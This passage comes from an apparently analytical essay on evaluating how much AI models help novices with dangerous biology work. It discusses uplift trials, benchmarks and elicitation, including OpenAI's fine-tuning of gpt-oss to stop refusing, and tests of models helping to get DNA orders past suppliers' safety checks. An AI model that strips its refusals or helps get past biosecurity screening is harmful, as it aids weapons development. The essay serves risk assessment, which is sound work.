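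Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That is a reasonable inference for cloning, but other evidence from 2026 suggests that it won't extend to every kind of laboratory advice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each agent saw the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision, then had to commit to the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met just over 40% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

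These decisions are more open-ended than the choice in the cloning task, which anyone could settle by examining the sequences closely enough. The laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one, so the scores may be somewhat harsh. Still, a novice whose experiment has just failed needs this kind of help. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge, though a novice, unlike a specialist, usually couldn't supply such a hint.

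### What replaying old prompts can settle

Researchers can use the trial's transcripts to test a new model without recruiting anyone. In a replay, they give a newer model a prompt that a participant wrote in 2025 and check the answer. Only the model changes, so a difference in accuracy must come from the model. Replays cost little, and researchers can run each prompt many times to account for variation in a model's answers. Replays work best where there is a clear right answer, as there was in the choice of components. In those cases, they can establish that newer models have stopped making a particular mistake.

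Longer conversations are harder to replay because each prompt is partly a response to the previous answer. Imagine that a 2025 model recommended the wrong component and the participant then asked how to use it. Researchers could replay that conversation in three ways, and each has a flaw:

- They could use only the first prompt. This is a clean comparison, but it leaves out the follow-up questions through which people often correct a misunderstanding.
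- They could keep the old model's answers in the conversation and ask the new model to continue. This tests whether it notices another model's mistake, which it would not have made itself.
- They could let the new model answer every prompt in turn. The participant's second question would then be about a component that the new model never recommended.

A second AI model could simulate the participant and generate new questions as the conversation changes. But its questions would probably be clearer than a confused novice's, and they would not be based on a real failed experiment.

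A correct answer in a replay also doesn't mean that the participant would have acted on it. Someone might distrust a correct answer, prefer a video, or follow a long, detailed answer less faithfully than a short one. The novices in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues didn't use some of the good advice they received, even though the study involved no laboratory work.

A replay also cannot cover people who hardly asked anything. According to Hong and colleagues, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The records also lack the files that participants uploaded to Claude models, which produced about a quarter of the text, because the researchers could not export those files. Anyone replaying a question about such a file may not have it.

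A replay can therefore show that an obstacle has gone, but only a new trial can measure how many more people would finish. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a trial every six months, but also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

### Weak models or missing skill?

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people normally learn laboratory work from hands-on mentorship, because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, as this suggests, a model trained mostly on text would lack what a novice most needs, however much its knowledge of biology improves.

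In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. On this view, an eight-week trial is long enough to learn the manual skills but much too short to develop expert judgment.

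The trial supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills, since many novices could evidently do the physical work at least once. Besides the control arm's success at cell culture, 22 people in the model arm and 18 in the control arm met a looser standard for making at least one of the two cloning products.

But 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice still failed to complete the task. Clumsy technique, a lack of time or poor instructions from a model about the later steps could explain their failures, and the counts don't show which did. We can't attribute all 17 failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, or assume that correct advice would have been enough for all 31 people who didn't make a workable choice.

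Rodriguez and colleagues also picked a step where they expected models to be useful, so that is where errors that better models would fix are most likely to be found. The cloning counts don't explain why virus production had a similarly low success rate, even though the researchers had supplied the DNA for that task and participants had fewer choices to make.

The reanalysis is not fully independent of one side of this dispute. SecureBio published the essay by Jia and colleagues nine days before the reanalysis, Mak is an author of both, and staff from SecureBio and RAND had helped with the original trial. These ties call for more caution about the interpretation than about the counts. I think that weak advice was a major obstacle in cloning, probably a larger one than the original coding suggested, and that the evidence for the other tasks is too limited to choose between the explanations.

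### Why the main result could stay the same

Better cloning advice would not necessarily have changed the trial's primary outcome, which was completion of all three core tasks. In the model arm, 14 of the 77 people produced the virus, and four of those 14 also succeeded at cloning. If everyone had succeeded at cloning, at most 14 people (18%) could have completed all three tasks, unless the time saved had helped more people produce the virus.

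A less generous assumption gives a much smaller change. If the other ten people who produced the virus had succeeded at cloning 41% of the time, about four more would have finished, making the result 8 of 77 in the model arm (10%) against 5 of 76 in the control arm (7%), still a null result. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could therefore find a clear benefit in cloning but no significant difference in the primary outcome, unless the new models also helped with the other tasks or the researchers recruited many more people.

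## Can a model become more useful after it has been tested?

A repeat of the Active Site trial could come out differently even with the same models it used in 2025. People might now write better prompts, connect the models to better software, or know which answers to distrust. These changes improve elicitation, so a result can go out of date even if no developer releases a new model.

### Early estimates of the gains

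In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) analysed fourteen techniques for improving a model after its initial training. They compared the techniques by how much extra computing power in training would have given the same improvement. If a technique raises a model's score to that of a model trained with five times as much computing power, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

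Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Teaching a model to use a search engine, a calculator and a few other tools produced a gain of more than 20 on factual questions and mathematics. Where a technique required further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could not afford to build a leading model could still improve one.

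These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from the papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which the techniques did well. Many gains were also narrow. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, produced an estimated gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tasks. Most of the benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so they provide little evidence about biology. Several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and web search, are also now standard, so the first test of a 2026 model usually includes them already.

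### Prompts and software tools

Better prompting is the easiest way to make a model more useful after testing, but the recent evidence that it helps in biology is weak. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested how well AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with software, operated specialist biology programs. The researchers gave the agents prompts with increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users who knew more. The extra detail helped with some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. The agents often failed because they mishandled data, which more biology in the prompt didn't fix. Lee and colleagues concluded that even someone with deep biological knowledge may be unable to predict which information will help.

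The evidence that tools make models more useful is stronger. *BioTool* (2026) describes 7,040 example requests to 124 biomedical tools. After training on these examples, a small model made such requests more accurately than leading proprietary models. Human evaluators also rated models' answers as more helpful and accurate when the models had the tools. However, each task needed only one request, so the result doesn't show that a small model could manage a longer project.

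New tools could matter a great deal for the cloning task in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues point out that biology-specific systems such as Biomni Lab, which appeared after their trial, make significantly fewer of the sequence-analysis errors that held their participants back. Righetti, writing for METR, adds that outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. A trial that starts soon after a model's release will miss those tools.

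### One model in several agent frameworks

An agent framework, also called a scaffold or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, returns their results and keeps it working through a task. Anyone with access to a model can change the framework without changing the model. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such frameworks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of coding tasks, depending on the framework. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude Opus 4 in a single framework raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. A better framework could therefore improve performance almost as much as a much newer model.

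*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether this effect shrinks as models improve, using three frameworks and five models on general research tasks, and rejected the idea. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks, while that of GPT-5.5 varied by 6. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. One framework also had different tools from the other two, which probably accounts for part of the gap. *AgencyBench* (2026) likewise found a gain of 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it ran in its maker's framework instead of a general one, though on only ten scenarios. The survey gives some evidence that the effect does shrink, since scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

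Other comparisons found that the framework mattered much less. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three frameworks on 642 coding tasks, the framework explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. Accuracy barely changed between frameworks for two of the three models, though one model used twice as much text per solved task in one framework as in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that a new framework can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. That could matter for misuse, because someone may need help with one particular step.

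Two benchmarks allow the same comparison in biology. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from real scientific projects, and the table gives biology scores out of 100. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) tests how well agents interpret published data on viruses, bacteria and toxins, and the table gives the percentage of attempted tasks they got right. Claude Code and Codex are frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, and PI is another.

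| Model | Benchmark | In Claude Code | In another framework | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | SciWorkBench | 43.5 | 34.3 (Codex) | +9.2 |
| Kimi K3 | SciWorkBench | 45.7 | 41.2 (Codex) | +4.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | SciWorkBench | 34.4 | 39.5 (Codex) | −5.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SciWorkBench | 21.2 | 36.5 (Codex) | −15.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | BioSecBench-Function | 50.3 | 43.0 (PI) | +7.3 |
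| Claude Opus 4.8 | BioSecBench-Function | 37 | 44.6 (PI) | about −8 |

No framework was best for every model, not even for two models from the same company. Testing Gemini 3.5 Flash only in Claude Code would have given a score of 21, although the model could reach at least 36. The results for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues left out tasks that a model refused, so a model can look better in a framework where it refuses more of the tasks it would have failed. If refusals count as failures, the gap between frameworks narrows to about 5 points for Opus 4.8 but stays at about 7 for Opus 5, so refusals explain only part of the difference.

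### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a risk assessment for such a release should cover the ways others could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the company's attempt to do this. They trained the larger model further in biology and web browsing, and trained it to stop refusing. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

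Most of the improvement came from letting the model browse and stopping it from refusing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because its safeguards made it refuse to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. The modified version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20% on the same questions.

Training on biology had clearer limits. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on questions about tacit knowledge, but lower on the company's other biology tests. The two models had about the same average score on four tests from SecureBio. OpenAI concluded that even this version of gpt-oss did not reach its High threshold.

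Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve the model's hacking ability and gained very little. The original model had not refused those tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Large gains seem most likely when something specific, such as a refusal or a lack of information, limits a model.

### Several models at once, and more skilled users

Combining answers can help a lot in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues cite a system in which a second model rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the best, with a gain of more than 26. In biology, Wallace and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which copies of gpt-oss answered each question independently and the most common answer was chosen. This did not improve results on the one test they reported, a set of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The copies probably had the same gaps in knowledge, which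 voting could not fill. Different models might have different gaps, and Wallace and colleagues list combining gpt-oss with other models among the methods that might have raised its scores further. Participants in the Active Site trial could consult several models at once, but Hong and colleagues did not report whether those who did so were more successful.

Users have clear room to improve, since the models in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants assigned to use a model never uploaded an image. Neither heavier use (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) nor uploading more images (0.95, 0.59 to 1.52) predicted success at cell culture, but these intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial benefit, especially from heavier use.

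The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill. Someone who asks a few good questions may learn more than someone who asks many bad ones. Participants had only four hours of training, so the trial can't show what they would have achieved after forty hours or a year of daily use. As people get better at using models, an old result very plausibly becomes too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

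### What a negative result establishes

A test shows what a model did with particular prompts, tools and users. Success shows that the model had the ability, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the test didn't draw it out. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound, because later techniques may raise it. Starace notes that METR also treats its estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete as lower bounds.

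For an uplift study, the argument applies to what people could achieve with the model, not to uplift. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model and 15% succeed with it. Two years later, better tools have raised the success rate with the model to 25%, but better websites and teaching videos have raised the rate without it to 20%. More people now succeed with the model, yet the risk ratio has fallen from 1.5 to 1.25. Even the original 15% isn't a strict lower bound, because a small trial can overestimate a success rate by chance.

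### When a test can still reassure

A test can give a useful upper estimate if the testers try harder than any likely user could. If a skilled team with a large budget, good tools and no safeguards in its way can't bring a model to a dangerous level, a less capable group using the same methods probably can't either. The study of gpt-oss came much closer to this standard than the Active Site trial, which tested novices with ordinary chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial's results as a worst-case estimate.

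The estimate also needs a margin for techniques that nobody has tried yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means adding protections before a model reaches the level thought to be dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. The size of the margin should depend on the gains already seen. If the dangerous level on some test were 60 points, a score of 50 would leave too small a margin, because a change of framework alone moved Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 15 points. A score of 20 would leave room for two such gains. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several techniques together add less than the sum of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

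By this standard, the gpt-oss result is only moderately reassuring. The modified model was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI already expected some successors of o3 to reach High. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not restore the biological data OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Restoring it might not have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on roughly twice as much biological data. Their result is best understood as an upper estimate for mid-2025 methods, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve.

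### Hosted models and released weights

A model can also become less useful to an attacker after a test. A developer that hosts its model can watch for new kinds of misuse, add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. The public versions of hosted models already refuse some requests. In tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's models refused 31.4% of attempts, Anthropic's 24.6%, Google's 3.9% and xAI's 0.7%. A trial without safeguards may therefore overstate the help an ordinary user would get from the same model. This protection depends on the developer noticing a problem and on the safeguards working.

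Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. People can use gpt-oss with any tool, framework or training data published since its release in August 2025, and OpenAI can't add a filter to the copies on other people's computers. OpenAI's assessment before release therefore had to remain valid for years, whereas an assessment of a hosted model needs to remain valid only until the developer can respond.

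OpenAI could do little about gpt-oss after releasing it, so it gave extra weight to how much the model added to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same extra training, so the true difference was probably even smaller. But they also warn that a series of open models could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. People will eventually abandon gpt-oss for stronger open models, so further improvements to gpt-oss itself will matter less than what the best open model can do with the best public methods. Neither the model nor the methods can be withdrawn once they are public.

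Most people will never match what OpenAI's researchers got out of the model. Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. But only one skilled group has to do this work and publish the result, and others had already released versions of earlier open models that no longer refused. A novice who downloads such a version still has to use it well and do the laboratory work. OpenAI's worst-case scores may therefore greatly overstate how much a model would help that person, while the Active Site result may greatly understate how much it would help a trained team with money.

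## Can automated tests fill the gaps between human trials?

Human trials take months, and models, tools and users' skills all change in the meantime. Between trials, developers rely mostly on benchmarks, which anyone with access to a new model can rerun within days. SecureBio wrote several of the best-known biology benchmarks and runs them on new models before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The 22 days between access and release would have covered about three of the eight weeks that the Active Site trial spent in the laboratory.

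A fast benchmark can substitute for a human trial only if its scores are also evidence of what people can do with the model. Hong and colleagues describe that link as "understudied" and point out that the most widely used biology benchmarks test factual knowledge and short tasks.

### What the tests cost

Creating a benchmark can cost as much as running a trial. Righetti, writing for METR, compares the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial with estimated costs of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

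Developers can reuse a benchmark on the next model, but Righetti argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks. If a benchmark's main value was to show that models did worse than experts, it loses that value once a model beats them, which has usually taken only months. A benchmark that cost $2.9 million and reassured people for six months would work out to $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for two trials a year at Active Site's price.

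The Virology Capabilities Test would still be cheaper, at $0.8 million a year, but it never had the six months that this figure assumes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average in February 2025, two months before the test was published. Righetti's argument is weaker for a benchmark that people also use to compare models with each other, because that use can continue long after models have overtaken the experts.

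### Four benchmarks and their scores

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, many with images. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct answer. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks the scores, lists 44% for o3 in April 2025 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline in SecureBio's latest chart is 21.6%.

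In July 2026, SecureBio's announcement *When AI outgrows our best scientists* described a successor, VCT-2, as "soon to be released". SecureBio now uses VCT-2 to test models and considers it harder to solve by shortcuts, but does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT-2 too. This suggests that shortcuts added little to its score on the original, unless the new questions are also easier.

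LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general laboratory biology, including cloning, DNA sequences and figures from papers, mostly in multiple-choice form. One part, ProtocolQA, takes published procedures, inserts an error into each and asks the model to find it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. The best scores more than doubled on ProtocolQA and the cloning questions, and Justen found that top models beat the experts on cloning without using any tools.

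The form of the questions greatly affects scores. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA so that models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on this version in February 2026, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 54%.

World Class Biology, also by SecureBio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer in their own words and are graded on a rubric of points to include and mistakes to avoid. Experts score under 15%. Models' scores have not risen steadily, unlike those on the virology tests. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%, GPT-5.2 56.2%, GPT-5.4 57.2% and the newer GPT-5.5 53.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on this test and on one about molecular biology techniques, but better on both virology tests and slightly better on one about human pathogens. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct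 jump in biological ability.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight AI models, acting as agents, could use software for three kinds of task: designing DNA fragments that fit together, writing code for a laboratory robot that joins them, and getting a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks. Paid biologists with coding experience did the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. All eight models, including two with publicly released weights, beat the median expert on all three kinds of task.

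| Test | Expert score | Earlier model | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.6% | o3 (April 2025): 44% | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026): about 61% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | Deep research (February 2025): at most 28% | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026): 43.8% |
| World Class Biology | Under 15% | GPT-5.2 (December 2025): 56.2% | GPT-5.5 (April 2026): 53.2% |
| ABC-Bench: fragment design | 33% | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025): 96% | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 100% |
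| ABC-Bench: robot code | 20% | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025): 51% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026): 100% |
| ABC-Bench: supplier checks | 22% | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025): 39% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026): 78% |

Experts scored low on ABC-Bench partly because Liu and colleagues required them to write code, whereas a biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that models beat the experts most consistently at coding. The baselines also come from only 9 to 13 people per task. A model's lead over these experts is therefore weak evidence that it is better at molecular biology.

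Liu and colleagues also checked one result in a real laboratory. In June 2025, they had o4-mini write code for a robot to join pieces of DNA, and an assistant ran the code and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task. But the researchers used a commercial kit that included the DNA, so the test did not require the model to choose components, the step at which many novices in the Active Site trial failed.

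### Why scores from different years are hard to compare

SecureBio leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer, so two scores on the same benchmark may be based on different sets of questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but its score covers only the questions it answered, which were less than 10% of the test. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of questions, and GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 fall to about 47% and 48%, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of both. The apparent decline in the scores may be partly due to a change in which questions the models answered.

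Differences in settings can also distort a comparison. In June 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio runs every model through the same process with identical settings, which removes that problem for the tests it covers.

Saturation is harder to fix. The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100%, often because some questions are faulty or ambiguous. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models and 14 general benchmarks, estimated that scores on two of the best-known benchmarks were levelling off at 94% and 92%. Researchers have to replace saturated benchmarks, so no single test stays useful for the whole period.

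In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that WMDP, a large set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, was largely saturated, and so was LAB-Bench, which had been published less than a year earlier. They made an exception for the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had called that test saturated in May, but the best score has since risen by about 17 points. The test was still useful for comparing models with each other, though no longer for showing that they were worse than experts.

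### Item response theory

An average score gives every question the same weight, including those that every recent model gets right. Item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how much each question reveals. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

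Suppose a is 1.5 and a new model generation raises θ from 0 to 2. On a hard task, with b = 1, the chance of success rises from 18% to 82%. On an easy task, with b = −2, it rises only from 95% to 99.8%, so the same improvement in the model would be hard to notice. For a model with θ = 2, the hard task provides about 60 times as much statistical information about its ability as the easy one.

A task can also be uninformative because it does little to separate strong models from weak ones. This can happen when a question is ambiguous or depends on an obscure fact that a strong model may not have learned. With a = 0.3, the same improvement would raise success on the hard task only from 43% to 57%.

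Researchers estimate a, b and θ by finding the values that best fit a table of which models succeeded at which tasks. This places models and tasks on one scale and can reveal redundant questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and found that 1 to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance. If two versions of a benchmark share some questions, the method can also make their scores comparable.

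In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used the method to examine what models have become able to do. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, though others still separate the leading models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

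The RAND finding is a good reason to distrust overall averages. If a benchmark had 80 tasks like the easy one above and 20 like the hard one, the average would rise from 80% to 96%. That could be mistaken for the last small gains before saturation, even though success on the hard tasks had more than quadrupled.

But once models succeed at the easy tasks, they can improve only on the difficult ones, which partly explains why the gains are concentrated there. The more important part of the finding is that those difficult tasks may be relevant to risk. Item response theory can't establish this, because it measures only how hard a task is for models. Deciding whether success at the task would help someone cause harm requires judgment about biology and attackers.

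The method also assumes that once ability is taken into account, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which recommends the method for AI benchmarks, warns that this assumption can be a problem for some of them. Several questions about one laboratory procedure, for example, may all depend on the same piece of knowledge. And θ has no natural unit, so a rise from 0 to 2 on a scale fitted to benchmark answers doesn't correspond to any particular number of extra novices succeeding in a laboratory.

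### What a leading indicator would need

To stand in for a human trial, a benchmark would have to be a leading indicator of uplift. Its score would have to rise before human uplift does, so that developers have warning, and by an amount that lets them estimate how much uplift will follow. The lead time would also have to be predictable for developers to know when to act.

The Virology Capabilities Test may meet the condition on timing. Leading models passed the expert average in February 2025, and the Active Site trial that summer found no significant difference. If a later trial finds clear uplift, the virology scores could be seen as more than a year's warning. It is equally possible that beating experts on these questions has little to do with whether a novice succeeds. The evidence so far fits both explanations, and only further trials can show which is right.

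Estimating how much models help people is a bigger problem for automated tests. Specialists and forecasters who knew the models' benchmark results predicted that about five times as many novices with models would finish the core laboratory tasks as actually did. Righetti concludes that risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from the benchmark results alone.

Models' scores don't reliably predict how well people will do with their help, even when people and models answer the same questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models scored about 70% as high as the best model on LAB-Bench, about half as high on questions about molecular biology techniques, and higher than it on the few questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Predictions based on the LAB-Bench ratio would have been too high for the molecular biology questions and too low for Humanity's Last Exam.

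Anthropic's planning trials from 2025 offer another small test. Claude Opus 4 helped people more with their written plans than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. It also beat Sonnet 4 on the two long virology exercises, but did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the short questions about biological weapons. Results on the long exercises therefore matched uplift more closely than results on the short questions did. That is plausible, since writing a plan is also a long exercise, but the evidence comes from only three models and very small groups of people. Scores on the long exercises also rose in the same model as uplift did, so they gave no advance warning.

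More pairs of benchmark scores and trial results would help, but they could also mislead. Scores on almost every benchmark have risen since 2020, and Righetti notes that they appear highly correlated across domains. If uplift also rises over the next few years, nearly any benchmark will seem to have predicted it, including one on school mathematics. To show that a biology benchmark is useful, researchers would need cases where it and a general benchmark predicted different trial results and the biology benchmark was correct.

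Such cases will accumulate slowly. At the pace Righetti proposes, one trial every six months, five pairs would take two years to collect. The same benchmark would have to remain informative throughout, which LAB-Bench did not. The Virology Capabilities Test has remained informative for 20 months so far, and models can still improve on it. Each trial must also be large enough to give a usable estimate. The Active Site result for the core tasks is so imprecise that we can learn very little about how it relates to a virology score by pairing the two.

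No biology benchmark has yet met both conditions. Developers can use benchmarks to decide which models most need a human trial, but not to estimate the trial's results.

### Why developers use them anyway

Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their main criticism was that such tests nearly always leave out the complications of real work, which makes a high score "highly ambiguous". They also doubted that some of the tasks were realistic, such as finding errors inserted into a published procedure. It is unclear what a model's skill at this would add for a person who could look up the correct version. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it asks about practical problems whose answers are hard to find online.

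They still valued benchmarks, partly because no other evaluations allow numerical comparison over time and between companies. Outsiders can also usually read sample questions and see what a public benchmark tests, whereas developers describe many of their internal evaluations too briefly for anyone to interpret. No one outside the companies could say, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

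For some decisions, a developer doesn't need to know the size of the uplift. During the assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested how a version with the separate safety filters switched off responded to requests for help getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks. Earlier models had refused all such requests without the filters, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so the fault mattered mainly if someone got round the filters or had permission to use the model without them. A human trial could not have found the problem and confirmed the fix in the three weeks before release.

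Liu and colleagues add that benchmarks can show whether a safeguard has worked. For instance, a developer that trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge can ask it the same questions before and after the training. The benchmark then directly measures what the developer wants to know, so nobody has to convert the score into human uplift.

### Tests for models that know more than their examiners

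Benchmarks have depended on experts to write questions and check the answers. Seth Donoughe, who announced in July 2026 that he was stepping down as head of SecureBio's AI group, argues that this method stops working when models outperform the best scientists. The experts then can't reliably supply correct answers, and a model loses marks when its answer is better than the official one. Donoughe also reports that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics, so some official answers may have been doubtful from the start.

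One solution is to ask models questions that no expert can answer without running an experiment. A model predicts the result of a new experiment, and researchers compare the prediction with what happened. OpenAI has begun to do this with an internal test called Bio-Probe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the test, which is built on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and some background, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have learned them in training.

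Twenty-one results make a very small test. If the questions were yes-or-no predictions with even odds, a model would have to get 15 right before researchers could confidently say it did better than chance. New experiments are also expensive, and each result loses its value as a test once it becomes public. OpenAI treats the test as exploratory.

Donoughe points out that experiments can't settle every question. There may be no quick way to check whether a new theory or a proposed line of research is a good one, and he thinks the most consequential science depends on such judgments. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench partly addresses this problem. It tests whether a model can invent a method for a prediction problem in computational biology, and measures the method's accuracy on data the model has not seen. Its separate score for originality still depends on someone's opinion.

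These harder tests are best suited to judging whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, which is the concern of Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2. They are much less suited to predicting novice uplift. The novices in the Active Site trial failed at tasks that trained biologists do routinely, and a model's ability to predict an unpublished experiment is little evidence that it can notice when a beginner's question leaves out half the necessary information. Donoughe himself warns that measuring the model alone can mislead, and wants researchers to study scientists and AI working together as seriously as they now study each separately.

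## How can a trial be repeated so that model generations can be compared?

To measure how much a newer model helps people, researchers have to run a trial in which people use it. An uplift study is not "a static benchmark that you can just re-run", as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues. Repeating an earlier trial with the newer model requires new participants, who will differ from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to the model.

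### What changes besides the model

If a team repeated the Active Site trial in 2027 and the model arm did much better than in 2025, the newer models might be the reason, but so might the volunteers' two extra years of practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience with language models affected how much people gained from them in cell culture, but they had so few participants that they could have detected only a large difference.

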